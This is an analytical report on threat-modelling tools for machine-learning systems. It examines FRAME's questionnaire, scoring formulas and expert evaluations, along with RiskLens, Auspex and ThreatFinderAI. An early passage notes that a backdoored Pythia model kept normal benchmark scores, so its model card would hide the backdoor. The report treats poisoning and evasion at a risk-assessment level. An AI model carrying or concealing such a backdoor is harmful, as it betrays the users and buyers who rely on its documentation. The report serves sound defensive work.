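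The buyer can answer many of the factual questions from model cards and datasheets. A good model card gives the model's type, task and test accuracy, and a good datasheet gives the number of examples, their sources and the labelling method. If the datasheet also lists the size of each class, the buyer can estimate which groups are most exposed to membership inference. Training accuracy is harder to find because suppliers mainly want to show how well a model performs on new data.

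The documents are weaker on security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes adding a security section to both. This section could record who was able to alter the data and what tests the supplier ran. Even then, a supplier that doesn't know its model is poisoned can honestly publish a clean record.

Good test results don't rule out a backdoor. Souly and colleagues compared the accuracy of a backdoored Pythia model with that of the original on eight standard benchmarks. Accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, and the backdoored model scored slightly higher on four benchmarks, so a model card for it would have looked normal.

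A buyer should use a model card to fill in facts such as the model's task and size, and mark the remaining questions "don't know" until the supplier answers them. The buyer can take backdoors seriously without knowing the exact size of the original dataset, but it needs to know whether the data came from the public web. It also needs to record which version of the model the card describes, because a supplier that offers a model online can replace it without the buyer changing anything.

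## How an interactive questionnaire adapts to the respondent

An interactive questionnaire can adapt to each respondent, whereas a paper form has the same questions for a shop and a hospital. The interactive version can skip questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant, reword questions to suit the system, ask follow-up questions in conversation, or show results that the respondent can correct. Some tools also draft a threat model from a diagram or existing documents, so people check a draft instead of answering questions. These methods save effort, but they also let the software make mistakes that the respondent may not notice.

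### Skipping questions

A questionnaire branches when an answer determines which question comes next. FRAME's published form doesn't branch, and its software removes impossible attacks only once all the answers are in. A branching version for the shop's fake buyer could start like this:

1. Can a buyer's reviews enter the training data?
   - Yes: ask how many reviews one person can add and who checks them.
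   - No: skip the other questions about poisoning.
2. What does a buyer see after posting a review?
   - Its score or its position in the list: ask how soon, and whether the buyer can compare two versions.
   - Nothing: skip the other questions about feedback.
3. Can a buyer collect reviews similar to the training data?
   - Yes: ask how many.
   - No: skip the questions about substitute models.

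Suppose the shop does retrain its model on buyers' reviews, but the product owner doesn't know this and answers no to question 1. The mapping by Shapira and colleagues lists 78 attacks, and 53 of them require the attacker to manipulate the training data, so this one wrong answer would remove two-thirds of the list. Even if the software first excludes every attack that requires scores or full access to the model, which this attacker lacks, the wrong answer would still remove 24 of the remaining 36.

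A wrong answer to question 2 could matter more. The product owner might choose "nothing" because the shop keeps its scores private, forgetting that buyers can see where a review appears. That answer would remove evasion by trial and error, which FRAME ranks highest for the shop, and model extraction, which it ranks fifth. None of FRAME's top five for the shop involves poisoning, so anyone who reads only the top of the list might not notice a mistake on question 1.

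Designers can limit the damage by branching only on facts that someone can check, and by treating "don't know" as a reason to keep asking. They can also ask about an important fact twice. For example, if the team answers no to question 1, a later question could cover what it does with new reviews once they are on the site.

FRAME removes attacks at the end, which takes more of the respondent's time than simple branching but can protect against a wrong answer. It keeps white-box attacks if the respondent reports either that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or that the model's feedback gives full access, during training or in use. One wrong answer therefore doesn't exclude these attacks if another answer is right. A form that skipped the feedback questions after the knowledge question would lose this protection.

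### Rewording questions

To customise FRAME's questionnaire, ChatGPT receives the owner's description of the system and rewrites the questions in terms of that system. The answer options stay the same. Here are three of the published pairs, in shortened form:

| Question | General version | Version for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Q7 | How severe would it be if an attacker replicated the model, for example for commercial gain? | How severe would it be if an attacker copied the model, for example to simulate their reviews' scores? |
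| Q13 | How easily can the threat actor compromise the labelling procedure? | How easily can the threat actor influence the labels, for example by giving feedback on whether reviews are helpful? |
| Q14 | Does the team do any manual feature engineering? | Does the team define any features by hand, such as length, sentiment or readability? |

The new versions of Q13 and Q14 are clear improvements. "Labelling procedure" might make the product owner think of paid staff who label reviews, while the reworded question reminds them that any buyer can vote. "Feature engineering" is jargon, but anyone who has worked on the model can say whether it measures review length.

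The change to Q7 is harder to judge because the two versions suggest different motives. The general version may make the respondent think of a rival that wants to avoid the cost of building its own model, while the shop's version will make them think of a fake reviewer who wants to practise. The second motive suits the fake buyer, but if the shop completes the form again for an employee who could sell the model, the example will describe the wrong harm and may lower the rating.

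Q23, on physical manipulation, has a more obvious problem. The general version is about how easy such manipulation is, while the shop's version is about whether it is realistically possible and includes a note suggesting the answer "Not Possible". ChatGPT might write the same note if buyers could add photos but the owner's description didn't mention this, even though a seller could stick a printed pattern on a product before photographing it. Respondents who don't know about such attacks have little reason to reject the suggestion.

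Rewording can also add facts. The shop's version of Q6, on leaked training data, says the data includes reviews "not intended for public display", which makes the leak sound worse. The published description of the system doesn't mention such reviews, although ChatGPT may have received a fuller description. The shop's version of Q19, on feedback during training, gives the example of seeing whether a review appears or stays hidden. A buyer would normally learn that from the finished model, so the example could easily lead a respondent to report training feedback that doesn't exist.

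Shapira and colleagues expect the rewording to make answers more accurate and consistent, but they don't compare answers to the two versions in their trials. An easy test would be to give half of a team the general questions and the other half the reworded ones, then check the factual answers against the system.

The rewording could also make systems harder to compare. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company with several models could complete the questionnaire for each and combine the risks in one list. If ChatGPT gives a frightening example for one model and a mild one for another, the order of that list will partly reflect the examples. Showing the general question beside the reworded one and adding a rule against recommending answers would both help. A more cautious method is to replace only a few words, such as "inputs" with "reviews".

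### Follow-up questions in conversation

On a fixed form, a respondent can answer "moderators check the reviews" without saying whether this happens before the reviews enter the training data. An interviewer would ask about that. A language model could too, but it has to choose questions that the respondent can answer.

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes an early trial in which the researchers gave ChatGPT a description of a simple application and asked for a threat model. ChatGPT offered a choice between modelling the whole system and a single component, and between two security frameworks, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS. A security engineer might have a preference, but the shop's product owner would have no basis for choosing a framework. It would be more useful to ask whether strangers can write any of the text the application reads.

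*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system with a more developed chat interviewer. The system, also called RiskLens, helps people assess a new AI product by finding past incidents that could happen again with that product. It covers AI risks in general, including accidents with no attacker, so it is broader than a threat modelling questionnaire. Its database contains 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt.

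The user picks a product or enters a name, description, technologies and purposes. GPT-4o then assigns the product a value for each of eight features, including the type of technology, the application domain and the target users. A ranking model compares these with the features of each incident:

relevance = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text·s + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for feature i and 0 otherwise, s is the similarity of their descriptions, the β's are learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology counts most, with a weight of 1.178, and a shared way of interacting, such as text or voice, counts least, at 0.489. The user sees the five highest-ranked incidents. For example, the incidents shown for a digital wallet included a privacy breach at Character AI that let users read other people's conversations.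 The two products have different purposes, but both hold private information.

With each incident, the user also sees a generated scenario for their own product, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, links to sources, and suggested countermeasures. The chat interviewer asks what the user thinks of these, and its follow-up questions depend on the product and the user's replies. The interviewer therefore collects feedback on results, whereas a threat modelling questionnaire needs facts about the AI system before it can produce results. The researchers used participants' comments to add 13 features to their own system, such as existing safeguards, the groups at risk and the country whose laws apply. These additions may help later users more than the participants.

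The 21 participants were graduate students and researchers, all with recent experience of AI, including 12 with three to five years. In a single session of up to two hours, each drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and revised the plan if their approach had changed. They then rated both of their plans. The revised plans scored higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, feasibility and confidence.

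In the diagrams, one participant started with technical risks and added ethical and governance concerns, while another turned a list of risks into a process with scenarios, priorities and countermeasures. A third said that their first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling", and that the incident descriptions and sources made it feel more defensible. Participants were more convinced that they were considering a wider range of risks than that they had become better at setting priorities.

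As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no control group, so it can't show that RiskLens caused these changes. People who spend an hour thinking about a plan will often improve it without any software. Nobody independent rated the plans, so participants may have felt more confident without producing better assessments. One participant said they should adjust their scores because the incidents were real. That is reasonable if the incidents are typical, but a public record over-represents cases that attract attention and omits serious attacks that nobody has reported. The study also didn't separate the effect of the chat from that of the incidents and scenarios, so it provides little evidence that follow-up questions lead to more accurate answers.

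### Results that the respondent can correct

People who can't think of an attack may still be able to say why a described attack wouldn't work on their system. Two RiskLens participants made corrections that required no security training. One pointed out that a privacy incident might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent, and another noticed that a generated scenario seemed disconnected from the incident it was based on.

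RiskLens users can also change the ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency directly. This is quick, but a team in a hurry to launch could lower an inconvenient rating without giving a reason. It is better to correct the answer that the rating is based on. Suppose the shop publishes new reviews in one batch each night, so buyers can't measure how long the model takes to score them. If the respondent corrects the answer about timing, the software can recalculate the score of every attack that depends on it, and colleagues can check whether the shop does publish reviews in batches.

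This works only if the respondent can see which answers led to a result. Google's report lists the questions behind each risk, five for data poisoning and one for denial of ML service. Readers can also use these lists to criticise the tool's reasoning. For example, the question about keeping malicious data out of the models appears under the use of unauthorised data, not under data poisoning.

Missing threats are much harder to correct than wrong ones. A respondent who sees only the top five attacks can object to any of them, but won't know that a wrong answer removed a sixth. So the results should also list the attacks that the software excluded, and the answer that excluded each one. A data scientist who read "no poisoning, because buyers' reviews never enter the training data" would spot the product owner's mistake.

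### Drafting from diagrams and documents

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that replaces most of the questions with a diagram or written description of the system. The team built it at JPMorgan Chase for professional threat modellers, and it covers software in general, not only AI. The tool's prompts contain knowledge from the bank's security teams, such as how they break a system into parts.

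Auspex works in two stages. In the first stage, a language model reads a diagram and describes the components, entry points, data flows and security boundaries. Further prompts turn this description into a shorter summary, a list of important features, and a list of components that the threat model must cover. In the second stage, the user chooses a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst, and the model lists threats. Separate prompts then sort the threats by type and by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The user can view and change the output along the way.

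Crossman and colleagues report that this takes minutes, compared with weeks or months by hand. However, each step builds on the text from earlier steps, so an error in the first description can spread to all the later ones. For example, a diagram of the shop might show an arrow from the review database to the scoring model without indicating whether the model learns from the reviews or only scores them. A language model describing the data flow may assume the more common arrangement and state it as fact.

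The bank's trial on eight of its systems suggests how often plausible threats don't apply. Experts who had already modelled each system by hand judged 85 of the 246 generated threats to be false positives, and they had rated 16 of those 85 as realistic. Experts can delete such threats, but the shop's product owner probably couldn't identify them.

ThreMoLIA is a plan for a similar tool for applications that contain large language models. It would retrieve relevant material from design documents, requirements, diagrams and earlier threat models of the same or similar systems. A language model would use this material to write the threat model, and would update it when the application changed. Automatic checks would give the result a "health score", and users could then refine their request.

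Jedrzejewski and colleagues expect difficulties with the documents. Companies use their own terminology and different styles of diagram, and some keep much better records than others. Too little material leaves gaps, while too much can dilute important details or exceed what the model can process. They also cite evidence that language models favour text written by other language models. The tool could therefore give more weight to mistakes in a threat model it produced earlier than to an engineer's notes.

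A configuration file lists the sources an assistant reads, including any that staff might forget, and nobody has to find time for an interview. But documents often describe the original design and can miss later changes that staff know about. Gaps are also easier to see in a questionnaire, because an unanswered question stays blank, whereas a language model can fill the gap with a guess that reads like the rest of the draft.

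RiskLens shows the problem on a small scale. GPT-4o assigned a value to each of the eight features for all 755 products in a later batch, and Tang and colleagues rightly note that complete answers aren't necessarily accurate. They suggest that future tools distinguish what a description states from what the software has inferred or what nobody has specified.

A questionnaire could use the same distinction to combine both methods. The software would fill in factual answers from the documents and quote the passage that supports each one. Where it found no passage, it would leave the answer blank and ask a person. In the shop's documents, it might find that reviews come from buyers' accounts but not whether those reviews enter the training data, so the data scientist would have to answer only the second question.

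## How answers become a ranked list of threats

The simplest way to turn answers into threats is to use rules that link certain answers to a threat. A rule for the shop might list data poisoning as a threat if buyers' reviews enter the training data and nobody filters them. Google's self-assessment works this way, according to Adkins and Venables.

Rules are easy to check and to change. Someone who disagrees with a result can find the answer behind it, and adding a rule about prompt injection doesn't affect the rule about poisoning. But rules only put a threat on the list or leave it off, so a shop where one buyer can add three reviews a year gets the same entry as one where a buyer can add three thousand. The list also doesn't help a team with 12 threats and time to deal with two of them choose which two. Scoring gives each threat a number so that the team can rank them, but it requires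 a way to combine answers that measure very different things.

### Adding or multiplying

Breier and colleagues add up the factor scores using a form of simple additive weighting, in which each score counts in proportion to the factor's importance. This gives the organisation three scores, one each for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They left out a step in which the evaluator compares options in pairs, because it would have required too many inputs.

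Adding scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for rating an organisation's overall security, but it can mislead when judging whether one attack will work. Suppose a poisoner needs a buyer's account, some feedback and a way into the training data. If the first two are easy to get (a score of 1 each) and the last is impossible (0), the attack can't happen, but the average score is 0.67. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0, which is correct.

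FRAME multiplies the answers together. If every answer were 0 or 1, this would be equivalent to requiring all the conditions to hold. Values in between represent conditions that partly hold.

### Which conditions and harms belong to which attack

FRAME starts from a table that Shapira and colleagues drew up from the research literature and refined with experts. For each of 78 attacks, the table marks which of 18 feasibility factors affect whether someone can carry it out, and which of the 11 harms in Q1–Q11 the attack would cause. The list is long because the table splits each type of attack by what the attacker knows and sees, so evasion alone has five entries.

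The table calls the fake buyer's trial and error with reviews "decision-based" evasion. Its feasibility by digital means depends on four factors: handmade features, checks on incoming reviews, the feedback a buyer gets, and how easily a buyer can submit a review. Its only harm is wrong scores for reviews the attacker chooses. Poisoning that degrades the whole model causes slower scoring of all reviews, more expensive retraining, and wrong scores for every review.

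These links affect the ranking before anyone answers a question. The table connects attacks that slow down a finished model only to Q9, on delays to particular inputs, and not to Q8, on delays to all inputs. A respondent who considers a shop-wide delay serious and a delay to one review trivial would therefore give these attacks a low score, even if the attacker's reviews delayed everyone else's.

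### From answers to feasibility

The software converts each answer about conditions into a number from 0 to 1, where a higher number favours the attacker. Shapira and colleagues don't print the number for each option. The software then multiplies the numbers for all the factors that matter to an attack:

F = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

It does this separately for the digital version of the attack, using the answer to Q22, and the physical version, using the answer to Q23.

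Products of this kind shrink quickly as factors are added. If every factor scores 0.5, an attack with four factors scores 0.0625 and an attack with ten scores about 0.001. Some of this drop is justified, since an attacker who needs ten things to go right is more likely to fail than one who needs four. But the score also depends on how finely the designers divided the conditions. If they ask two questions about the same obstacle, that obstacle counts twice.

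To spread out these small numbers, FRAME takes their logarithms and rescales them:

scaled feasibility = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) across all attacks, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The most feasible attack always gets 1 and the least feasible always gets 0.

### Success rates from published attacks

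FRAME estimates how often a feasible attack would succeed using results from published research. Shapira and colleagues searched selected journals and conferences for papers from 2010 onwards, and used ChatGPT to extract the attacks, the systems attacked and the success rates. A paper that tests white-box and black-box versions of an attack on both text and images produces four records.

The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. They don't explain how they scored each record, so the average could mean that most records were perfect and a few were useless, or that each had a few mistakes. The kind of mistake also matters, because a wrong author's name is harmless, while a wrong success rate is used directly in the risk score.

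When FRAME assesses a system, it looks for records that match both the attack and the system. If it finds any exact matches, it uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average of the success rates, with closer matches counting more. Suppose an attack succeeded 90% of the time on similar text models and 60% of the time on all kinds of models. Shapira and colleagues don't give their weights, but if the closer group had three times the weight, the estimate would be (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) / 4, or 0.825.

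One exact match can therefore outweigh dozens of close ones, even if it comes from a single experiment. Other attacks may have no close matches. Attacks on integrity make up 94% of the records on text systems, and most of the rest concern privacy, so the estimates for attacks that slow down the shop's model probably come from research on other kinds of system.

Published success rates also come from experiments, where attackers usually don't have to worry about a moderator closing their account. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) warns that relying too heavily on academic research into these attacks oversimplifies the problem in practice. Success also means different things for different attacks. If a paper on membership inference reports accuracy, and FRAME records this as the success rate, an attack no better than a coin toss scores 0.5. An evasion attack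 that scores 0.5 fools the model half the time, which is a real threat.

### Harm, and a likely misprint

FRAME also converts the ratings of harm to numbers from 0 to 1 and combines them for each attack. Shapira and colleagues print this formula:

I = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …

where each h is the severity of one harm. They write that I rises with the number of harms and their severity, but the formula does the opposite. One harm of 0.75 gives an I of 0.25, adding another of 0.5 reduces it to 0.125, and a single harm with the maximum severity of 1 reduces it to 0. The worst attacks would get the lowest scores.

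Subtracting the product from 1 fixes this:

I = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …

The same two harms now give 0.75 and 0.875. This version has a well-known precedent in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. aevolu's *CVSS Calculation explained* gives one software maker's formula for a flaw's impact as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), where C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

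The published results also suggest a misprint. The shop's owners considered attacks on integrity the most harmful, and FRAME ranked those attacks highest, which would be unlikely if severe harms lowered the score. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the scores to confirm this, because its answers are confidential. Shapira and colleagues posted the paper on 24 August 2025 and had not posted a corrected version by 28 August. They may have done so since, so anyone building a tool from the printed formulas should check. The calculations below use the corrected formula.

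### The final score

The likelihood of an attack by one route is its scaled feasibility times its success rate. FRAME then combines the digital and physical routes:

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

If someone could fool a passport gate digitally with a likelihood of 0.5 and physically with a likelihood of 0.4, the total likelihood would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. This assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. An officer who checks every passport might stop both, and then 0.7 would be too high.

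The risk score is 10 × L × I, so it runs from 0 to 10.

Finally, FRAME sets the scores of some impossible attacks to zero under two rules, one for white-box attacks and one for score-based attacks. Multiplication alone wouldn't do this, because a partial answer such as "decisions" still leaves a positive score.

The rule for score-based attacks keeps them on the list if the attacker sees scores either during training or while the model is in use, without checking which of the two a particular attack needs. If the shop's respondent wrongly reports that buyers see scores during training, score-based evasion stays on the list, although it needs scores from the finished model. Neither rule checks whether the team retrains its model at all, and the lowest answer to the question about retraining is "very rarely", so a model the team never retrains can still get a score for some kinds of poisoning.

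### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a simplified shop with three possible attacks and only a digital route. It leaves out ε. "Tampering" means changing the model's parameters directly.

| | Evasion | Poisoning | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the conditions | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 five times | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.01 |
| Natural logarithm | −1.386 | −3.466 | −4.605 |
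| Scaled feasibility | 1 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severity of harms | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Combined harm | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Risk score | 4.5 | 2.48 | 0 |

For poisoning, the scaled feasibility is (−3.466 + 4.605) / (−1.386 + 4.605), or 0.354, and the risk score is 10 × 0.354 × 0.8 × 0.875, or 2.48. Poisoning succeeds more often and does more harm than evasion, but evasion ranks first because poisoning depends on more conditions.

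Tampering is difficult but possible, would usually succeed and would do the most harm of the three. It gets 0, the same score as an impossible attack, only because the least feasible attack on the list always gets 0, and tampering is the least feasible here.

### Small changes that reverse the order

The rescaling causes other problems too. The table below shows what happens to the scores in the example when only the list of attacks or its overall feasibility changes.

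| Change | Evasion | Poisoning | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2.48 | 0 |
| Every attack becomes ten times less feasible | 4.5 | 2.48 | 0 |
| Add an attack with a feasibility of 0.0001 | 4.5 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Add an impossible attack, with ε = 0.001 | 4.5 | 4.40 | 3.91 |
| Add an impossible attack, with ε = 0.000001 | 4.5 | 5.83 | 6.67 |

Suppose the shop begins to verify every buyer's identity, which makes every attack ten times less feasible. The shop is much safer, but no score changes, because each logarithm falls by the same amount and the gaps between them stay the same.

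Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company could combine the results for several models in one list, but FRAME's scores don't mean the same thing for every model. Relative scores may be enough if the purpose is only to set priorities within one system. The scaling may also explain some of the difference between systems in their trials, such as the much higher score for slowing down the satellite than for slowing down the shop.

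Relative scores aren't reliable within one system either. Adding a far-fetched attack to the list sets a new bottom for the scale and raises the score of every attack between it and the top. In the example, this reverses the order, although nothing about evasion, poisoning or tampering has changed.

An impossible attack has a similar effect, except that ε now sets the bottom of the scale. Shapira and colleagues don't state the value of ε. If it is 0.001, evasion ranks first and tampering last, but if it is 0.000001, the order is reversed. Real assessments probably include impossible attacks, because FRAME scales over the whole catalogue and some answers, such as "no feedback", appear to count as zero.

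The rescaling also weakens the effect of the question about how easily the attacker can submit inputs. In the printed formulas, the answer multiplies the digital feasibility of every attack by the same number, so it cancels out as the identity checks did. "Very easy" and "very hard" lead to the same scores as long as ε is negligible and no attack is impossible. If the software applies the answer only to attacks that the mapping links to submitting inputs, the answer would affect the scores, but the formulas don't include that restriction.

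The same cancellation affects the physical route. The scaled feasibility is the same whether an attacker would find it very hard or very easy to put something in front of the passport gate's camera. At the shop, where physical manipulation is "not possible", every physical product is 0. The highest and lowest values are therefore equal, and the formula divides zero by zero. The software presumably treats this as a special case.

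The simplest remedy is to leave out the logarithm and the rescaling, and multiply feasibility, success rate and harm directly. The example's scores would then be 1.13 for evasion, 0.22 for poisoning and 0.09 for tampering. Adding another attack to the catalogue wouldn't change them, and verifying buyers' identities would reduce each to a tenth. But attacks with many conditions would score very close to zero, so the designers would have to be more careful not to count the same obstacle twice.

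Another approach is to estimate losses. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values, to model how large the losses might be, given the likelihood of each attack and a range for its impact. These estimates can show that a new control is worthwhile even when the order of the threats stays the same. But someone has to supply the likelihoods and ranges, and a respondent who struggles to say whether poisoning is "easy" or "hard" will find them even harder to estimate.

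### The published ranking for the shop

Shapira and colleagues give these scores for the real review-ranking system:

| Attack | Aim | Score | After adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | Integrity | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion with a substitute model | Integrity | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system down, guided by timing | Availability | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system down with a substitute model | Availability | 2.737 | 2.737 |
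| Model extraction | Privacy | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The attack names here follow the paper's text. Its ranking figure has the same scores but attaches them to different attacks, and gives the highest score to an attack that slows the system down. That figure is probably wrong, because the figure showing the effect of retraining agrees with the text.

The gap between evasion and everything else is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the other three is unreliable because only 0.167 separates them and one different answer could rearrange them. For example, if the respondent changed their rating for a copied model from one that counts as 0.5 to one that counts as 0.75, the score for model extraction would rise by half, to 4.023, and the attack would move from fifth place to third.

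Trial and error might also deserve a lower score, because the fake buyer has to post many reviews, which the shop could notice. FRAME has no question about how many attempts an attack takes, and the experts who reviewed the results suggested adding one.

Scores from the other trials raise doubts about how closely FRAME matches success rates to each system. Evasion by trial and error scored 7.48 for both the email security system and a system that ranks product photos. It scored 5.984, exactly 0.8 times as much, for both the shop's reviews and a system that judges the relevance of products. The simplest explanation is that FRAME used the same likelihood of success for all four systems, and that the owners of two of them rated the harm one step lower. If so, research on emails, photos and text led to the same estimate to three digits, which is unlikely if the estimates came from different records.

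### Scoring a defence

The last column of the table shows the effect of adversarial retraining, in which a team trains its model on examples of attacks labelled with the correct answers. If the mapping lists this defence as known to work against an attack, FRAME multiplies the attack's old score by the success rate that researchers observed after retraining. Both evasion scores fell to 30% of their previous value, below the scores of the three other attacks. Shapira and colleagues describe these success rates as specific to the system, but 30% is also the figure in their made-up example of the calculation.

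The old score already includes a success rate, so this method counts success twice. If evasion worked 60% of the time before retraining and 30% afterwards, its score should halve, but multiplying it by 0.3 cuts it by 70%. The method would be correct if the multiplier were the share of previously successful attacks that still work, but Shapira and colleagues define it as the attack's success rate in tests with retraining.

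The mistake could change which threat the shop deals with next. The definition implies that the new success rate, 30%, should replace the old one. If the old rate was 60%, trial-and-error evasion would then score 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.6, or 2.992, and remain the shop's biggest threat. If the old rate was 80%, evasion would score 2.244 and fall below the other three attacks, as in the published table. Shapira and colleagues don't give the old rate, so the shop can't tell from the published figures whether to keep working on evasion or turn to the attacks that slow its system down.

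## Whether the resulting threat models are accurate

Checking a tool's arithmetic isn't enough to judge its accuracy, because a questionable formula can still rank the right attacks first. The finished threat model also has to be compared with something outside the tool. Nobody has a complete list of the real threats to the system being modelled, so researchers use substitutes, and the meaning of "accurate" can vary widely depending on which substitute they chose.

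### Four standards of accuracy

| Standard | How researchers apply it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system's owner | They show the owner the result and ask whether it is right | Threats the owner has never heard of, and wrong facts the owner supplied |
| Agreement with experts | They ask security experts to judge the result | Threats that neither the tool nor the experts thought of, and local facts the experts don't know |
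| Coverage of an expert's threat model | Experts model the system separately, and the researchers check how many of their threats the tool also names | Threats the experts overlooked, and useless entries on the tool's list |
| Coverage of known flaws | They run the tool on a system with a recorded set of flaws and count how many it names | Flaws nobody has recorded, and useless entries on the tool's list |

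Suppose, as before, that the shop's product owner wrongly believes that buyers' reviews never enter the training data. The tool then gives poisoning a low score, and the owner agrees with it. An outside expert who reads the owner's description of the system would probably agree too, because the description contains the same mistake. An expert who modelled the system from scratch might talk to the data scientist and learn that the reviews are used. A test on a copy of the system with a known route for poisoning would expose the mistake regardless of what anyone believed.

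The two coverage standards are therefore harder to satisfy, but they don't penalize a tool for listing threats that aren't real. If the shop has ten real flaws and a tool lists 100 threats that include all ten, its coverage is perfect even though 90 entries waste the reader's time. Its precision, the share of listed threats that are real, is only 10%. A tailored threat model is supposed to be short, so a test that measures only coverage can reward a long, untailored list.

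None of the four standards directly tests whether a ranking is in the right order. To find out whether evasion is a bigger risk to the shop than model extraction, someone would have to attempt both attacks and measure the damage.

### FRAME's trials on six systems

Shapira and colleagues used the two agreement standards. In each trial, the developers and researchers who had completed the questionnaire saw the top attacks and answered "agree" or "disagree" on whether these were the most significant risks to their system. They agreed in all six trials. For the system that ranks product photos, however, the reported agreement covers only the top three attacks.

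This is weak evidence, because the same people had already entered into FRAME which harms mattered most. If they had rated wrong scores as very harmful, FRAME would tend to give a high rank to attacks that cause wrong scores, and they would recognise their own priorities in the result. Disagreement would have been more informative, since it would have suggested that the software had distorted their answers.

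Three experts in adversarial machine learning then read the system description, the definition of the threat actor and FRAME's results. They discussed each system and completed one evaluation form together. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated how well the whole ranking reflected real risk, how accurate the score of each top-five attack was, and how relevant each of those attacks was to the system.

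| System | Whole ranking | Accuracy of attack scores | Relevance of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 9 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Email security | 9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Product photos | 8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Satellite beams | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Product relevance | 8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |

The reported average ratings are 9 for the whole ranking, 9.2 for the accuracy of attack scores and 8.9 for relevance. These ratings are opinions on a scale whose steps have no fixed meaning, so a 9 doesn't mean that FRAME got 90% of the threats right.

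Shapira and colleagues describe the experts' agreement as independent, but the experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it. It is easier to find reasons for a plausible list than to notice what is wrong with it. A close match would have been much stronger evidence if the experts had first ranked the attacks themselves. Rating as a group also hides disagreement, because a 9 could mean that all three experts would have given a 9 or that two of them deferred to the third.

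The mobile network and the satellite received the highest ratings. FRAME may have worked best on these two systems. But the three raters were experts in attacks on machine learning, and they may have found it harder to object to a ranking for a specialised system such as a satellite than to one for product photos, since anyone who has shopped online can imagine what a dishonest seller would do.

Rating accuracy and relevance separately is useful because FRAME can be accurate about an irrelevant threat by giving it a low score. For the product relevance system, the experts rated the relevance of an attack that reconstructs training data at only 2 out of 10, yet their accuracy ratings for the system's five attacks averaged 9.4. Both can be right, because FRAME had scored that attack at only 1.468 out of 10. It appeared in the results only because FRAME presents five attacks however low their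 scores are, and a minimum score for inclusion would have kept it out.

The experts had less opportunity to point out missing attacks. They rated only the top five attacks, and answered "yes", "partially" or "no" on whether FRAME covered integrity, privacy and availability. For the photo system, they answered "partially" for privacy. Shapira and colleagues note that the system's owners considered privacy the least critical objective. That may justify ranking privacy attacks low, but it doesn't show that FRAME included the right ones.

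### What a generic list would have scored

None of the six trials compared FRAME with a generic list, so the ratings can't show how much the questionnaire contributed. A rough check is possible from the published results, in which evasion by trial and error and evasion with a substitute model are in the top five for every system and take the top two places for four of the six.

Consider a fixed list of five attacks:

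- evasion by trial and error
- evasion with a substitute model
- clean-label poisoning with a substitute model
- slowing the system down with a substitute model
- model extraction

This list would match 20 of the 30 places in the six top-five lists without anyone answering a question. It was written with hindsight, so a list written in advance would probably match fewer. But the experts might also have considered some of its other entries relevant if they had seen them.

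The overlap may be reasonable, because most of the attackers in the trials were outsiders with limited feedback, who may well have similar options against any system. FRAME also scored and ranked the attacks differently for different systems. But if two-thirds of the entries are predictable, high relevance ratings are weak evidence of tailoring. The other ten entries, such as the privacy attacks on the email system, are more interesting, and a comparison with a generic list would have tested whether experts valued them.

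### Recreating an expert's threat model

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a more demanding test. Its tool, ThreatFinderAI, uses a drawing instead of a form. The user chooses a security goal, such as confidentiality, and an asset to protect, then draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI-related assets, such as data and models. The software looks up threats to the drawn assets in published catalogues, and the user decides which threats to keep.

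Four experts first made a threat model by hand for a healthcare platform that collects and shares clinical data and trains models on that data. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They examined ten areas of concern and found 44 threats.

Seven other people then watched a video tutorial, received a description of the platform, and modelled its threats with ThreatFinderAI. None of them reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. The original experts compared the results with their own threat model. The table also gives each participant's rating of the tool on the system usability scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100.

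| Participant's degree | Experience of AI | Found all relevant threats? | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 55 |
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 70 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 85 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | No | 52.5 |
| Information systems | Little or none | No | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 75 |
| Law | Little or none | No | 45 |

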